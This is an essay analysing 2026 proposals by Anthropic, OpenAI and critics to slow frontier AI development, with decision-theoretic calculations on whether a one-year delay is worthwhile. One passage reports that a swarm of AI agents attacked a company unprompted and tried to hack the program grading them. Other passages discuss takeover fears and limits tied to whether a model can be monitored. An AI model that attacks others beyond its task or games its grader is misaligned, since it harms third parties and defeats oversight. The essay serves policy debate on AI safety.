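In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement reprinted in full in Clark's *Import AI 467*. They warn that automating AI research could push capabilities "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They do not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Their implicit rule makes slowing down conditional on what others do, and they do not mention future generations.

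Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already adopted a similar condition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, which took effect in February, made pausing depend on a lead over competitors.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thinks "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic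 countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He says this does not mean halting progress.

Amodei's reasoning is closest to expected value, although he gives no probabilities. He weighs a lower risk against delayed benefits, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Neither of his two reasons for slowing down refers to future generations. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

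OpenAI's proposals rely more on thresholds. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that the company published on 29 September for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The guidelines are a step towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear regulators already rely on such arguments. A strict safety-case rule would forbid training until the developer had made its case, but OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", and the guidelines do not cover deployment. The company used firmer language about recursive self-improvement without human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes it as saying that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely".

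### What changed in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. The company had also paused some training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας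 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore miss some of the most dangerous progress.

The same post contains the statement closest to Jonas's imperative. OpenAI's leaders say they would give up superintelligence altogether if building it meant humanity would lose "control over its own future". On this view, no benefit could outweigh that loss, which would fall mostly on later generations, although the leaders do not name them in that sentence. The company does not say who would enforce the limits.

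*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published on the same day, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would begin with an experimental 14-day period, and it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

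Some critics apply stricter rules. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explicitly aims to minimise existential risk, which is close to maxipok. Lifland (2026), writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate a long slowdown with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver has to stop, not just slow down as Amodei would.

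### What a year of delay must achieve

Nobody in this debate has said how much safer one more year would make the world. The calculation below, which is not from any of the proposals, shows how much safer it would have to be to justify a year's delay. "Launch" here means deploying a superintelligence that either causes an existential catastrophe or succeeds and ends most deaths.

The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount each year to 0.75 per cent of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. Let S₀ be the chance of a safe launch now, S₁ the chance after a year's delay, and m the share of people who die during that year. People now alive gain from the delay if:

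S₁ × (1 − m) > S₀

With m at 0.75 per cent, the delay has to raise the chance of a safe launch by slightly more than 0.75 per cent of its present value. If that chance is 80 per cent now, it has to reach 80.6 per cent. Bostrom's model assumes a constant yearly mortality of 1 in 40, which would raise the requirement to about 82.1 per cent but overstates how many people will die in the next few years.

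The formula leaves out the value of the year itself, which is small if a safe launch would give people centuries of life. It also counts every death equally, and giving more weight to young people's deaths would make the delay easier to justify.

On the Total View, the main drawback of waiting is instead the chance x that something else destroys humanity's future during the year. The delay is worthwhile if S₁ × (1 − x) > S₀, so AI risk has to fall by at least about x. Only the last column below includes x, which it sets at 0.1 per cent.

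| Chance of a safe launch now | Rise needed for people now alive, 0.75% mortality | Same, 2.5% mortality | Rise needed on the Total View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 points | 1.28 points | 0.05 points |
| 80% | 0.60 points | 2.05 points | 0.08 points |
| 95% | 0.72 points | 2.44 points | 0.10 points |
| 99.5% | No rise is enough | No rise is enough | 0.10 points |

This requirement is stricter when a launch would be less dangerous. If the risk is 20 per cent, a year's delay has to remove only 3 per cent of that risk to benefit people now alive. If the risk is 1 per cent, it has to remove three-quarters. Two people who care only about those now alive can therefore disagree about a delay because one of them thinks AI is already fairly safe.

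Removing 3 per cent of a 20 per cent risk seems well within reach. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough to be highly confident of making superintelligence safe. He may be right, but a year's delay can be worthwhile even if launching afterwards would still be very dangerous.

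### The same year under each rule

Suppose the risk from launching is 20 per cent now and would be 18 per cent after a year in which every developer waited. Other existential risks again add 0.1 per cent during that year. Waiting then gives an 81.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.82 × 0.999), compared with 80 per cent for launching now. People now alive gain as well, because their figure is still 81.3 per cent after subtracting the 0.75 per cent who die during the year.

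The table also includes a one-year delay that lowers the risk only to 19.7 per cent. In the last column, only one developer waits, and there is an even chance that a less careful rival launches first, in which case the risk is 30 per cent. The bargaining row assumes 60 per cent credence in a person-affecting view and 40 per cent in the Total View, and takes the worst outcome on each view as the disagreement point.

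| Rule | Everyone waits, risk falls to 18% | Everyone waits, risk falls to 19.7% | One developer waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas's ban, strict reading | Do not launch, now or in a year | Do not launch, now or in a year | Do not launch |
| Risk limit of 1% | Keep waiting | Keep waiting | Keep waiting |
| Maxipok | Wait | Wait | Launch now |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Wait | Wait if credence in the Total View is above about 0.3% | Launch now |
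| Nash bargaining | Wait | 60% chance of launching now | Launch now |

When a joint delay removes 2 percentage points of risk, every rule rejects an immediate launch. The person-affecting view and the Total View both favour waiting, so the result doesn't depend on the credences in the two theories or the exchange rate between them. People therefore have a good reason to support a joint delay without first settling whether future generations count.

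The rules would still differ on what to do after the year's delay. Jonas's ban, read strictly, forbids launching at an 18 per cent risk just as it does at 20 per cent, so the delay is acceptable only as part of not launching. A limit of 1 per cent would require a wait of about 28 years if the risk kept falling by a tenth each year. OpenAI's proposed limits concern capability and monitoring, so a developer could meet them without showing that the chance of catastrophe was below any particular figure.

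The looser reading of Jonas's ban allows a gamble to avert the worst evil. Curing diseases and ending poverty would not usually qualify, but Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If that would be a catastrophe for humanity, going ahead to prevent it qualifies. This gives developers a large loophole, since each can claim that its own launch would avert a catastrophe caused by somebody else's.

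The rules' verdicts differ more when the risk falls only to 19.7 per cent. Maxipok still favours waiting, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 80 to 80.2 per cent. But the figure for people now alive falls to 79.6 per cent, which is equivalent to about 32 million of them losing their lives after a safe launch. Even if each of those lives would have lasted 1,400 years, the total is small beside the 70 trillion future lives in Greaves and Ord's example. Under expected choiceworthiness, a credence of about 0.3 per cent in the Total View is therefore enough to justify waiting.

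Bargaining gives the person-affecting view much more influence, and the default can again give one side a veto. The agent for the person-affecting view has the veto if development continues by default, but the agent for the Total View would have it if the law forbade launching without a licence. A delay has an advantage over a decision to approve or refuse a technology because its length can vary. If most of the safety gains came in the first few months, the agents could settle on a delay of that length.

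### How much time the November measures buy

A year is much longer than anything the companies have committed to. Lifland estimates how long each of the November measures would delay dangerous capabilities. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The figures for the waiting periods refer to the arrival of AI that could do nearly all white-collar work, and those periods would have to continue while AI research became fully automated. The last two columns apply the arithmetic above, starting from an 80 per cent chance of a safe launch.

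| Measure | Delay | Deaths in that time | Rise needed for people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | 0.3–0.5 million | 0.003–0.005 points |
| 14-day waiting period | about 4 weeks | 4.8 million | 0.05 points |
| 60–90 day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 18–26 million | 0.17–0.25 points |

The six-week delay gains so little time because research continues during it, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Anthropic says it is using the six weeks to improve the new model's security and alignment. That work could reduce the risk without delaying anything.

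Häggström finds the 14-day period absurdly short. Even on his optimistic assumption that dangerous self-improvement takes six more generations of models, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days. But a short delay also does little harm. If a year would remove 2 points of risk at a steady rate, four weeks would remove about 0.15 points, three times the reduction needed to justify the delay for people now alive. Häggström's objection is convincing as a reason to ask for a longer period, and Lifland also recommends more than 90 days.

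### When rivals keep going

No company could launch a superintelligence today, so "launch now" means developing at full speed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A developer that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its lead well before the year ended.

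In the table's last column, the chance that whoever launches does so safely is 0.5 × 82 + 0.5 × 70 = 76 per cent, which is worse than the 80 per cent from going ahead. If the rival would launch at the end of the same year, waiting alone is still better than going ahead on the Total View when the chance of the rival launching first is below about 16 per cent, and for people now alive when it is below about 11 per cent. Anthropic's condition about having a lead therefore makes sense under expected value and maxipok, but not under the strict reading of Jonas's ban, because a rival's recklessness does not justify gambling with humanity's existence.

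The condition is also easy to abuse. Every developer has a commercial reason to believe that its rivals are close behind and less careful. If they all reason this way, none of them waits, even though all would prefer a joint delay.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other side waits. Whether that is true here depends on how much winning is worth. Suppose two equally careful developers face a 20 per cent risk if either launches now and an 18 per cent risk if both wait. Each values winning a safe race at w times as much as a safe outcome for everyone. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning. Leaving out deaths and other risks during the year, a developer gains by racing against a rival that waits if:

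0.80 × (1 + w) > 0.82 × (1 + w/2)

This holds when w is above about 5 per cent. Below that level, each developer prefers to wait if it is sure the other is waiting too, so evaluators who can confirm this may be enough to sustain an agreement. Above it, a developer would cheat even if it trusted its rival, so an agreement needs penalties. If a year of waiting would halve the risk to 10 per cent, a developer would cheat only if w were above about 29 per cent. Evidence that a delay improves safety therefore makes an agreement more stable as well as more valuable.

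The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more general model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one case, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is cut. The article concludes that Amodei relies too much on export controls and too little on sharing evidence of accidents with China. This is a fair criticism of his case for a joint slowdown. But export controls could still make it safer for the leader to pause alone, because a laggard with fewer chips needs longer to catch up.

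Verification is harder between countries than between American companies. Amodei takes the SALT arms-control agreements as a model for limits on recursive self-improvement. The article points out that satellites can count missiles, but that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, though China would have to let them in.

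Political leaders have shown little interest in a joint delay. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", which amounts to giving w a very high value. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The two governments have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could at least help them share evidence of the danger.

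A pause by one side might persuade the other to join. Lifland supports an early American pause partly to signal to China that the United States is serious. In the table's example, where the rival would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of launching first, the signal would need about a 68 per cent chance of working to justify waiting alone for a full year. Lifland's plan is less risky than waiting the full year because the United States would resume development, as slowly as it safely could, if negotiations failed.

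Conditional promises can also reduce what a company gives up by slowing down first. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. The leader would give up little, since the promise ends when the lead does. But the promise covers only releases, so a company could keep using its unreleased models to build better ones. AI Impacts doubts that a wider agreement is as difficult as people claim, because the heads of four leading companies have all said AI poses a huge risk, and they could simply talk to one another. They could probably agree on a delay, but they could not bind China.

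### Objections to slowing down at all

Some critics fear concentrated power more than fast progress. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who would open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible instead of slowing it. Howard says that if Anthropic really wanted to slow the frontier, it would stop using its best model for its own frontier research and give everyone else access to it. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch without explaining who would control the officials. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors.

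Maxipok gives little weight to this danger, because a future in which a few companies or officials hold too much power need not be an existential catastrophe. An expected-value calculation includes it. In the main example, a joint year raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 81.9 per cent. If the agreement also entrenched the leading companies and made every good future more than about 2.3 per cent less valuable, it would do more harm than good on the Total View. A temporary delay would probably not have such a lasting effect, but a permanent licensing body run by the companies might. But Howard's alternative, spreading self-improving AI widely, would make any later slowdown much harder to enforce.

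Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but does not trust the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Such a company might gain from rules that keep its competitors behind. This is a good reason to let outsiders set and enforce the pace, and Amodei's second essay moves partly towards that by proposing legislation. But Anthropic's possible gain has little bearing on whether the benefits of a year's delay would outweigh the harms, which depends on the same probabilities whoever proposes the delay.
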